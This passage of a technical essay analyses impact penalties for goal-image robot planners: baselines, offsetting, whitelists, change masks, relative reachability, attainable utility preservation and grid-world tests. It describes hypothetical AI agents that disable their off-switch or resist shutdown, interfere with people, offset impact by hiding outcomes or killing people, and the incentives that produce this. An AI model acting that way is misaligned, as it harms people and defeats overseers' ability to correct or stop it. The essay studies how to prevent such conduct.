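The first term compares the rewards that the agent expects in the two states. The second compares the distributions $P$ of next states. $W_1$ is the least average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

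A planner that works from goal images has no reward, so *JEPA-Bisim* drops the first term. It trains a second encoder, on top of DINOv2, that places states close together if they evolve alike. In the comparison with limited data, this planner's success rate fell by only 8% on average, from 36% on the original background to roughly 33% with the new backgrounds and moving dots. DINO-WM did better on the original background but averaged roughly 25% under the changed conditions.

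Taken literally, the shortened formula would make every distance zero and so discard every difference. Let $M$ be the largest distance between any two states. Without the reward term, no distance can exceed $\gamma M$, so $M \leq \gamma M$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $M$ must be zero. Toso and colleagues recognise that their loss allows this collapse, and prevent it by requiring the latents to keep a minimum spread. They exempt the direction of greatest variation, where they had found the background. The method therefore relies partly on nuisance features varying the most, which may not be true in a kitchen.

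Suppose a filter based on dynamics works there as intended. Two kitchens that differ only in their light evolve alike, because a kettle lifts off the counter in the same way at noon and at dusk. Two kitchens that differ only in the vase evolve differently, because the arm can lift the vase, tip it over or collide with it in one and has nothing to touch in the other. The same is true of the kettle. The filter therefore removes the difference in light and keeps the differences in the kettle, the vase and the post. Two of the three incidental differences, the vase and the post, survive because the robot can act on them.

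The reward term could have distinguished the vase from the kettle. If the reward depends only on the kettle, a kitchen with the vase and one without it yield the same rewards, and the distance between them is zero as long as the vase is out of the arm's way. The planner would then have no reason to remove the vase, or to avoid knocking it over. But someone would have to supply that reward, and the goal image was meant to avoid the need for one.

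### Learned goal costs

Other researchers keep the encoder and change how the planner measures distance. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's adapter is a small network that transforms each patch's numbers before the comparison. They trained it on the order of frames within successful episodes, so that later frames would score closer to the goal than earlier ones. They also used failed episodes that came near a successful route. In a second test, a U-shaped maze, the adapter raised the success rate from 82% to 96%.

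This training needs a signal for when an episode has succeeded, and that signal can carry information about what matters. In the mazes, success depends on the ball, which is also the only thing that moves. If the adapter were trained in kitchens where success depended on the kettle, while vases and post came and went at random, it might learn to give vases little weight. It would then do so on every later task, including one where the sender wants a vase moved. The training also requires a lot of experience, with a single simulated pair of rooms taking 6,121 episodes.

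*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) replaces the straight-line distance with the length of a path through a graph of recorded scenes. The largest gains came on goals that were physically far away. This measure should depend less on how many patches an object covers and more on how many steps it takes to move it. The vase might then add about as much to the distance as the kettle. That is fairer but no closer to what the sender wants, because the path still ends in a kitchen without a vase.

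Sakib and colleagues keep the same distance measure but give the planner nearer targets. When the target was a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, the planner solved 65 of the 72 episodes it had failed with the final goal image. Matching the arm's recorded pose also moved the object. Their full method links the world model's training frames into a graph and takes targets from the shortest route to the goal, though the last target is still the whole goal image. On PushT with distant goals, this raised success from 5% to 71%.

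*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* describes one of two systems that use information from outside the image. The system adds a term to the score the planner minimizes, which compares the predicted end state with a numerical description of the goal. If that description listed only the kettle's position, an error in that position would add to the score on top of whatever the kettle's image patches contribute. Differences in the vase would count as much as before unless the designer also reduced the weight of the image.

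*Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* goes further and replaces the goal observation with a latent that a small network predicts from a target pose, such as where a cube should end up. Planning toward that latent worked as well as planning toward a full observation of the goal. When the pose left something unspecified, such as the position of the arm, the network also needed the latent of the current scene. Without it, success fell by up to 10 percentage points. In the kitchen, a network of this kind could combine the kettle's target position with the current state of the counter, including the vase. It would also need an input identifying the kettle as the object to move.

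### Policies trained by hindsight relabelling

Some robots follow goal images without a planner or an explicit measure of distance to the goal. They use a policy, a network that takes the current view and the goal image and outputs an action. Developers usually train the policy by hindsight relabelling. They take a recording of a robot, pick a moment in it, and label a later frame as the goal. Whatever the robot did in between counts as a correct way to reach that frame. No one has to record what the operator was trying to do, and even a failed attempt can be used as an example of how to reach the scene it ended in.

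Assran and colleagues trained Octo, one of the systems they compared with V-JEPA 2-AC, in this way. Octo was a policy already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on random segments from a collection of table-top recordings, with goal images up to 20 time steps ahead. Suppose that in one of these recordings the operator accidentally nudges a spoon slightly to the left while putting a cup on a plate. Relabelling turns this into an example of how to reach a scene with the cup on the plate and the spoon in its new position, so the accidental change becomes part of the goal.

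Such a policy learns to estimate how likely each action $a$ is, given the current scene $s$ and the frame $g$ that followed. By Bayes' rule, and assuming for simplicity that the features $g_j$ of the later frame change independently of each other once the scene and the action are fixed,

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto P(a \mid s) \prod_j P(g_j \mid s, a)$$

If no action affects the light, its factor is the same for every action and cancels, much as the constant did in the planner's distance. The vase's factor does not cancel, because when an object in the recordings is on the table in one frame and gone a few seconds later, the arm has nearly always removed it. A policy that has learned this will respond to a photograph without the vase by reaching for the vase.

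The recordings contain hardly any examples of the opposite case, in which an object is missing from the goal image and the robot correctly leaves it in place. Sundaresan and colleagues tested how well a policy trained on goal images works when there are extra objects on the table. A developer could create the missing examples by editing objects out of the goal frames while keeping the recorded actions. The developer would need to know which objects the operator did not want to move, because only those could be edited out.

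## Penalties on distance from a reference scene

The simplest impact penalty for a planner that works from a goal image is a second distance, measured from a baseline scene such as the kitchen as the robot found it. The rest of the planning loop can stay the same. For a single object, we can work out what the planner will do with a few lines of algebra.

### One threshold for the kettle and the vase

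Let $x$ be how much of a change the robot has made, from 0 (the object is as it was when the robot started) to 1 (it is as the goal image shows it). Suppose the full change lowers the goal cost by $w$ and raises the unweighted penalty by $v$, and that both move in proportion to $x$, as absolute distances do along a straight path. The object's contribution to the total is then

$$w(1-x) + \lambda v x = w - (w - \lambda v)\,x$$

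This is a straight line in $x$, so its lowest point is at one end. The planner makes the change in full if $\lambda < w/v$ and not at all if $\lambda > w/v$.

If both terms use the same encoder and the baseline is the starting scene, $w$ and $v$ are equal, because each is the distance between the same two latents. Returning the kettle lowers the goal cost by 6 and raises the penalty by 6, and removing the vase changes each by 10. The threshold for λ is therefore 1 for both changes. With any λ below 1 the robot returns the kettle and removes the vase, and with any λ above 1 it does neither.

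The result holds even if the scene doesn't divide neatly into objects. Let $z_0$ be the latent of the starting scene. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as L1 does, and any λ below 1,

$$\lVert z - z_g \rVert + \lambda \lVert z - z_0 \rVert \;\geq\; \lambda\big(\lVert z - z_g \rVert + \lVert z - z_0 \rVert\big) \;\geq\; \lambda \lVert z_g - z_0 \rVert$$

The goal latent $z_g$ reaches this lower bound, so no scene scores better than the one in the photograph. With λ above 1, the starting scene scores best by the same argument, and a better encoder would not help in either case.

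In a real kitchen the robot can't reach $z_g$ exactly, because the light has changed. An object's $w$ can then be smaller than its $v$, but not larger, because a change that moves the latent by $v$ can bring it at most $v$ closer to the goal. Each threshold is therefore at most 1, and thresholds may differ between objects. A λ of 0.9 might happen to permit the change to the kettle and forbid the change to the vase, or the reverse, depending on how each object looks in the current light.

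The short cut and the omelette had thresholds of 0.2 and 20 because the reward for each was set separately from its impact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example with no such gap between thresholds. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison, but the penalty per kilogram is the same for both. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a lower one risks toxic waste. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, but in the kitchen there is no better value to find.

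The thresholds do separate if the penalty uses a different measure from the goal cost, though not always in a useful way. Suppose the penalty is one unit for each object the robot moves. The thresholds are then 6 for the kettle and 10 for the vase, so at λ = 8 the robot removes the vase and leaves the kettle. To get the opposite result, the penalty has to be higher for vases. At 5 units for the kettle and 20 for the vase, the thresholds are 1.2 and 0.5, and λ = 1 gives what the sender wants. But with these settings the robot would also leave the vase in place for someone who wanted it put away. Penalties on lost options, the subject of the next section, are meant to derive differences in penalty between objects from what the agent could still do afterwards.

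### Squared distance stops partway

Most latent planners use squared distance. Squaring both terms, again with one encoder and the starting scene as baseline, gives

$$w(1-x)^2 + \lambda w x^2$$

The slope is zero at $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which doesn't depend on $w$. At λ = 0.25 every object stops 80% of the way to its pictured position, and at λ = 1 it stops halfway. For any positive, finite λ, the robot moves each object only part of the way.

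A kettle that started a metre from its goal position would stop 20 cm short, quite possibly in mid-air. Getting it within 4 cm, the tolerance for the cube-carrying task described earlier, would require a λ of no more than about 0.04. At that weight, the robot would also move a vase 96% of the way to its position in the photograph.

This calculation assumes that the latent changes in proportion to the object's position, which is only roughly true of real encoders. It also assumes that the robot can stop partway. If the vase must be either on the counter or out of the picture, the planner compares a penalty of $w$ for leaving it with a penalty of $\lambda w$ for removing it, and the threshold is 1 again.

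### Four choices of baseline

The threshold of 1 came from measuring the penalty from the starting scene, so a different baseline might seem to avoid the problem. The table shows the penalty under four baselines. In this version of the example, a flatmate eats some bread while the robot is working, from a loaf that appears in both pictures.

| Baseline | The robot returns the kettle | The robot removes the vase | The flatmate eats the bread |
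|---|---|---|---|
| The starting scene | Penalty rises | Penalty rises | Penalty rises |
| The scene if the robot had done nothing since the start | Penalty rises | Penalty rises | No effect |
| The scene if the robot had done nothing in the latest step | Penalty rises for that step | Penalty rises for that step | No effect |
| The goal image | Penalty falls | Penalty falls | Penalty rises |

The kettle and the vase have the same entry in every row. The baselines differ in how they treat changes that happen while the robot works, but the vase arrived before the robot started.

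The argument for using the starting scene as the reference assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, an idea Lindner and colleagues take from earlier work. That is a fair reason to leave the vase alone, but the sender wants the kettle moved because its current place does not suit them.

Penalizing distance from the starting scene also gives the robot a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a small grid world called Sushi, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without knocking the sushi off the belt. It scores 0 for taking the sushi away and 1 for leaving it alone. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting scene as the baseline, two of the three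 penalties tested lowered the score to 0, because a person eating the sushi counts as a departure from that scene. The third did no harm only because the moving belt kept the penalty at its maximum whatever the agent did.

A goal image creates the same incentive even when no penalty is added. Each slice of bread the flatmate eats makes the kitchen less like the photograph, so a planner that could predict this would gain by moving the loaf out of reach.

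The inaction baseline, the scene as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes the part of that incentive that comes from the penalty. Someone would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized when it is eaten. With this baseline, all the penalties came close to the ideal score in Sushi. Krakovna and colleagues computed the baseline with a perfect model of the grid world. A robot's planner could estimate it by using its world model to predict what happens if the arm stays still. But a model trained only on recordings of a robot arm at a table would probably predict that the loaf stays put.

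Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent driving it does nothing. If the penalty is measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to it. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means losing power, and a kitchen robot's gripper opens when it loses power, then dropping the vase becomes the default once the robot has picked it up.

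The stepwise inaction baseline is the scene that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in its latest step only. Each change then counts once, when the agent makes it. However, comparing the scenes only at the end of each step can miss delayed damage. If the robot rests the vase on a sliding pile of post, the vase is still intact at the end of that step. When it later falls, the baseline includes the fall, because the vase would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing in that later step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore predict what would follow from both the actual scene and the baseline if the agent stayed inactive, and compare the results.

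A stepwise baseline works badly with squared distance because many small steps add a smaller total penalty than one large step. Moving an object the whole way in one step adds $\lambda w$ to the penalty, but doing it in $n$ equal steps adds only $\lambda w / n$. A planner that looks one action ahead and measures each action from the latest scene closes a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the remaining gap with each action. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the object is 99% of the way to its pictured position after three actions. At $\lambda = 4$, a fixed baseline would stop it at 20%, but with the stepwise baseline it gets almost 99% of the way in twenty actions. A developer could accidentally cause this by resetting the baseline whenever the camera takes a new frame.

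Using the goal image as the baseline avoids penalizing the robot for requested changes, but it also avoids penalizing incidental ones. If both terms use the same distance, the total is $(1+\lambda)\lVert z - z_g \rVert$, and the planner ranks its candidates as it would with no penalty. If the penalty uses another measure of distance from the goal image, it gives the robot a second reason to remove the vase.

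### Offsetting and the pink car

The inaction baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, and from then on the agent is penalized at every step if its own vase is intact. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points, and put the vase back on, which is called offsetting. This didn't happen with the stepwise baseline, which penalized the agent for the rescue only once.

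A goal image protects against the simplest form of offsetting. The agent in the grid world earned its points for the act of rescuing the vase and lost nothing by putting it back. A planner that scores the distance to a goal image loses its gain as soon as it takes the kettle back off the shelf. Any λ low enough for the robot to put the kettle there is also low enough for the robot to leave it there.

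Consequences that the photograph doesn't show have no such protection. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. If people notice that their cars are pink, that is also a change from what would have happened had the AI stayed inactive, so the AI could reduce its measured impact by obscuring their vision. The entry also describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was.

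Once the kettle is back on its shelf, the sender will make tea, using some of the water and milk. None of this would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so a robot with an inaction baseline and a good enough world model could lower its penalty by leaving the kettle on the shelf and hiding the tea. Current planners are unlikely to find such a plan because they look only a few steps ahead.

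Some offsetting is useful. Lindner and colleagues retell an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out, because the wind may otherwise knock over a vase indoors. They call offsetting desirable when the agent undoes something it did only as a means to the task, and undesirable when it undoes the consequences of completing the task. For the kitchen robot, closing the cupboard after taking out the kettle would be desirable and hiding the tea would not. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

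One response to offsetting is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete, much as a goal cost does. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept harmful side effects. Rewarding every such state also gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because it keeps receiving reward after the task is done.

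They suggest using a causal graph instead, a diagram of which facts cause which others. For a task with a definite goal state, the task's consequences are the facts that follow from that state in the graph. The agent must leave those alone and may offset anything else. Tea follows from the kettle being on its shelf, but an open cupboard door does not, so the method classifies both correctly.

But if the goal state is everything in the photograph, it includes a counter with no vase. The method would then forbid the robot to undo any consequence of the vase's absence, such as guests arriving to find no flowers. Arbital raises another difficulty for any rule that exempts the consequences of success. If the pink paint consists of self-copying machines, their spread is also a consequence of the cars being painted. Similarly, the kitchen shelf, if loose, might give way under the kettle an hour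 later.

### Whitelisting

Whitelisting lists the changes that the agent may make and penalises all others. In one version, the agent keeps an estimate of what each object in view is, and receives a penalty when an object turns into something else in a way the list doesn't allow. A vase that breaks into shards adds to the penalty unless the list includes that change. A list of permitted changes fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones, which, as Arbital points out, can become inadequate when an agent gains the ability to affect new things.

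This version protects the vase from being broken but not from being moved, because a vase moved to the hall is still a vase. Listing changes of position too would solve the kitchen problem. If the only permitted change is "the kettle goes to its shelf", the robot can return the kettle and has to leave the vase and the post alone. But then the list contains the request, and whoever wrote it has already told the robot what the photograph left out. A manufacturer who wanted one list for every household would have to permit moving ordinary objects, including the vase, between ordinary surfaces, or the robot could do very little.

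The Sushi case is a problem for whitelists because they specify which changes are allowed but not who may make them. When the person eats, a full dish becomes an empty one. If that change isn't on the list, the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish away before the person gets to it. Adding the change to the list removes this incentive but also lets the agent empty the dish into the bin without penalty.

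The designer could instead have the penalty count only unlisted changes that would not have happened without the agent. This combines the whitelist with an inaction baseline, so the penalty no longer gives the robot a reason to stop the person from eating. But it also brings back a form of offsetting. If the robot saves a vase from breaking, the intact vase differs from the baseline, and unless the list permits rescues, the robot can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break after all.

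### Bring about, preserve or ignore

What the sender wants is for the kettle to match the photograph and for the rest of the kitchen to stay as it would have been. A planner can pursue both if it has a change mask. Let $m_i$ be 1 for each patch that should match the goal image and 0 for each patch that the robot should leave alone, and let $b_i$ be that patch in the inaction baseline. The objective is then

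$$\sum_i m_i \lVert \hat z_i - z_{g,i} \rVert_1 + \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i)\, \lVert \hat z_i - b_i \rVert_1$$

Suppose the mask is 1 on the kettle's six patches and 0 elsewhere. Returning only the kettle gives a loss of 0, and leaving the kitchen alone gives 6. Removing only the vase gives $6 + 10\lambda$, and returning the kettle and removing the vase gives $10\lambda$. Any positive λ now gives the right answer, and today's light no longer matters outside the kettle's patches, because the baseline has the same light.

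The mask has to cover the kettle's starting position as well as its destination. If the kettle is now on the table in full view, picking it up changes the patches there. With six of those patches marked 0, the move adds a penalty of $6\lambda$, and any λ above 1 keeps the kettle on the table. Because the encoder mixes information between patches, a small penalty would remain even with a perfect mask.

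Patches that show the robot's arm need a third label that keeps them out of both sums. The arm has to cross patches that the robot should otherwise leave alone, so if it was out of view at the start, reaching for the kettle raises the penalty before anything useful has happened. Hu and colleagues likewise leave the arm out of the comparison with the goal image. In one of their examples, the ordinary pixel cost did not fall as the robot carried out a workable sequence of movements, but the cost without the arm did.

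Ignoring the vase would be a mistake, though, because the planner would then be free to knock it over. *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner in which the user picks pixels in the camera image and says where each should go, for example 10 cm to the left. The planner minimizes the expected distance between those pixels and their destinations, summed over the predicted steps. It puts no penalty on movement elsewhere in the image. A user who picked only a pixel on the kettle would not be asking the planner to remove the vase, but the planner could still knock the vase over if it was in the way. To protect it, the user could also pick a pixel on the vase and give its current position as the destination.

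The distinction between preserving and ignoring is older than goal images. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked with planners whose goals are logical statements. Such a planner may change anything its goal doesn't mention. In one of their examples, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They added two kinds of constraint, both defined relative to the state of the world when the agent receives its command.

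The stronger constraint is called "dont-disturb". If a condition holds at the start, no step of the plan may make it false, even if the agent has to refuse the command. For example, the agent may not delete a file that has no backup, but it can make a backup before deleting it. The weaker constraint, "restore", lets the agent disturb a condition during the plan if it restores the condition by the end. A robot that has to move some glasses to reach the kettle could put them back afterwards. When a restore constraint conflicts with the goal, the goal takes priority.

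When the goal is a photograph of the whole scene, this order of priority behaves much like the penalty weight. As a logical goal, the photograph requires the kettle to be on its shelf and the counter to have no vase. If restore constraints covered the whole kitchen, the goal would override them and the robot would make both changes, as it does when λ is below 1. If dont-disturb constraints covered the whole kitchen, they would prevent both changes, as the penalty does when λ is above 1. To get the right result, someone has to apply dont-disturb to the vase and not to the kettle.

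Benchmark designers already have these labels, as in the "do no harm" test that Batra and colleagues proposed. *RoboPRO* (2026), a test of robots working among obstacles, measures how much the state of non-target objects changes and the force between the arm and its surroundings.

Software can draw a mask once someone has named an object. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) produces masks from an object's known position in a simulator, from its colour, or with a trained object detector. A detector could outline the kettle or the vase equally well. If the software instead sets the mask to 1 wherever the photograph and the camera view differ, the goal term includes the vase's patches, and the robot removes the vase whatever the value of λ.

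## Penalties on lost options

A change mask requires someone to specify which parts of the scene the robot should leave alone. Other penalties are meant to work without such labels by measuring what the robot could still do afterwards. A photograph of a counter may look the same whether the robot put a vase in a cupboard or smashed it, but smashing it should incur a far larger penalty because the robot can no longer put the vase back.

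### Relative reachability

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows policy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with every step it still has to take, and is 0 if it can never get there. With $\gamma = 1$ and no chance events, it records only whether the agent can get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

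$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has brought about and $s'$ is the baseline.

In an example kitchen, the kettle is either on the table or on its shelf, and the vase is on the counter, in a cupboard or in pieces, which makes six states. Each action moves one object or smashes the vase. The baseline is the starting scene, with the kettle on the table and the vase on the counter. As before, the kettle accounts for 6 units of distance to the goal image and the vase for 10. Shards on the floor are outside the image.

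| Final scene | Distance to the goal image | Penalty, γ = 1 | Penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle on its shelf, vase on the counter | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Kettle on its shelf, vase in the cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Kettle on its shelf, vase in pieces | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Smashing the vase puts four of the six states out of reach, so at any positive penalty weight the robot puts it in the cupboard instead, as intended. But the robot still removes the vase from the counter, because doing so incurs no larger a penalty than leaving it there and brings the scene 10 units closer to the photograph. With $\gamma = 1$ the robot makes both changes at any weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it makes both up to a weight of about 343 and neither above that. The exact tie at 0.05 is peculiar to such a small example, but any change that one action can undo will incur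 only a small penalty.

### Panes and loaves

A robot can match some incidental details of the goal image only by making an irreversible change. In the earlier window example, the photograph shows a cracked pane, but someone has since replaced the glass. Cracking the new pane would put every state with an intact pane out of reach, which is half of all states. If the crack covers 3 patches, making it gains 3 and incurs a penalty of $0.5\lambda$, so the robot leaves the pane intact at any weight above 6. Moving the kettle incurs no penalty when $\gamma = 1$. A robot with a weight of 10 would therefore return the kettle and leave the pane intact, whereas a penalty on distance from the starting scene could not reliably separate the two changes.

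Suppose the sender wants a loaf sliced, and the photograph shows the slices. Slicing the loaf also puts half the states out of reach. If the change also covers 3 patches, its threshold is again 6, so the weight that stops the robot from breaking the pane also stops it from slicing the loaf. The penalty depends on what a change destroys, regardless of whether the sender wanted the change.

Every plan that slices the loaf incurs the same $0.5\lambda$ penalty for doing so, so this penalty doesn't affect the choice among those plans. The robot still has a reason to avoid smashing the vase on the way, but a weaker one. Smashing the vase normally adds a penalty of 0.67, but it adds only 0.33 once the loaf is sliced, because half of the states with an intact vase were already out of reach. Doing nothing avoids the penalty, which is why the robot leaves the loaf whole when the weight is high.

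### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with reward functions. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each one the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most discounted reward it could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

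$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

This is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

This small example leaves out the kettle and uses two randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. Reward A gives 0.2 per time step while the vase is on the counter, 0.9 while it is in the cupboard and 0.5 once it is broken. Reward B gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 in the same three states. The robot starts with the vase on the counter and can take three actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the results are as follows.

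| Action | Attainable under A | Attainable under B | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.67 | 7.24 | 0 |
| Put the vase in the cupboard | 8.30 | 6.97 | 0.06 |
| Smash the vase | 4.70 | 7.60 | 0.22 |

Neither reward has anything to do with keeping vases intact, yet the penalty for smashing the vase is almost four times the penalty for moving it. A robot that has moved the vase can still pursue either reward, while one that has smashed it is limited to whatever reward it can get from the pieces. The choice of rewards matters, because reward B happens to be higher for broken vases, and a penalty based on it alone would be nearly the same for both actions.

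AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that expects to be switched off can increase what it could obtain under almost any reward function by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The drawback is that AUP also penalizes useful gains, such as freeing a jammed drawer.

In their experiments, the agent could not avoid losing options when it reached the goal, because the episode then ended and it could earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing was therefore the full $\lambda$, which reduced the reward from 1 to $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished.

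### Future tasks and interference

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues started from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that someone may want another task done later in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase now, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase for a dinner party. So the agent receives an extra reward for what it could still do:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

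$F(i)$ is the probability that future task $i$ comes up, with every possible state equally likely to be the goal. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task $i$ from state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count. $D(s)$ is 1 once the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before then.

In this form, the reward gives the agent the same reason to meddle as the starting-scene baseline did, since a flatmate who eats the bread makes every future task that needs bread impossible. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive and test for it by setting the reward for the current task to zero. The incentive exists if any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

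The incentive to interfere arises very easily. In the paper's smallest example, the world drifts irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the drift whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds if state 0 is more than a hundredth as likely as state 1 to be a future goal.

Their remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents could have finished it, so the value of task $i$ becomes

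$$V_i(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

Suppose the reference robot would need three steps to put flowers in the vase. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that task is worth 0.73 to a robot that left the vase alone. It is worth 0.59 to a robot that put the vase in a cupboard and now needs five steps, and 0 to a robot that smashed it. A robot that moved the vase next to the flowers needs only one step but still gets 0.73. The reference robot let the flatmate eat the loaf, so tasks that need bread are worth 0 whether or not the real robot saved any.

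When nothing happens by chance, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. *Low impact agency* (2023) classes both relative reachability and AUP as penalties on differences in value between the agent's state and a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that the interference incentive disappears in worlds without chance. Worlds with chance are harder because the agent has to know what would have happened on a particular day, and an average over all days isn't enough. For example, if a visitor knocks over a vase on one day in ten, the robot should let it happen on that day and keep the vase safe on the other nine.

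The proof covers only the extra reward. A planner with a goal image still has an incentive to keep the loaf uneaten, because the photograph shows it that way.

### The open door

The reference agent acts from the beginning of the task, whereas AUP starts a new branch at every step. Krakovna and colleagues explain their choice with the earlier shopping example, in which wind through an open front door knocks over a vase.

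With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the prediction assumes that it will do nothing more. One step later, the baseline includes both the open door and the broken vase. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't undo the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. An agent that compares itself with one that stayed in the house, where the vase is intact, has a reason to close the door. A kitchen robot that opens a freezer faces the same problem with the food inside.

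Predicting only one step ahead causes a different error. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, someone will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Compared over a single step, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, because the agent could still disable it a step later. Compared with being off, the penalty is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. They correct this by predicting nine steps ahead, with the agent idle after its first action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent whose forecasts assume idleness can jump but can't plan its landing. If a robot's gripper opens when it is idle, the forecast for every lift of the kettle would include dropping it.

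### Tests in grid worlds

The first tests used worlds of a few dozen states. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The quickest route pushes it permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. The longer route is also irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. In the 2018 experiments, a penalty based only on whether the baseline was still reachable therefore reached its maximum on both routes, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability or a version of AUP, it took the longer route. But Krakovna and colleagues had chosen the weight for each penalty using a hidden score that counted side effects, so the result depended partly on prior knowledge of what to avoid.

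The 2020 experiments avoided this for the "exact" agents, which computed the future-task reward in full, by using the highest weight at which the agent still earned its full task reward. "Network" agents estimated the future-task reward with a small neural network. The test worlds included Box, Sushi, Vase, which has a vase on the shortest path, and Soko-coin, where two or three boxes stand in the way of the same number of coins. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or of interferences for Sushi.

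| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
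| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Soko-coin is the best test of unavoidable losses. Coins vanish when collected, so an agent given extra reward for being able to return to its starting state loses that reward with the first coin. After that, the extra reward no longer discourages side effects, and the agent pushed every box against a wall. The exact future-task agents collected the coins and went around the boxes. With three boxes the exact method was already too large to run, and the network left about one side effect per episode.

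Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five grid worlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards. AUP behaved as intended in all five, while relative reachability failed in two. The researchers attribute the difference to AUP's baseline and to its penalizing gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to pass with the same design choices. In their version of the Box world, five random rewards were enough for AUP to work.

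### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by the test's designers, says that reachability penalties and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran AUP on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). The agent earned points for growing grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The side-effect score measured how far the agent had disturbed green patterns around the grid, though neither its reward nor its penalty was defined in terms of green cells.

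The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an encoder network to compress the resulting pictures of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to make this number as high as possible, and 3.9 million learning the task with a penalty for changing how high it could make the number.

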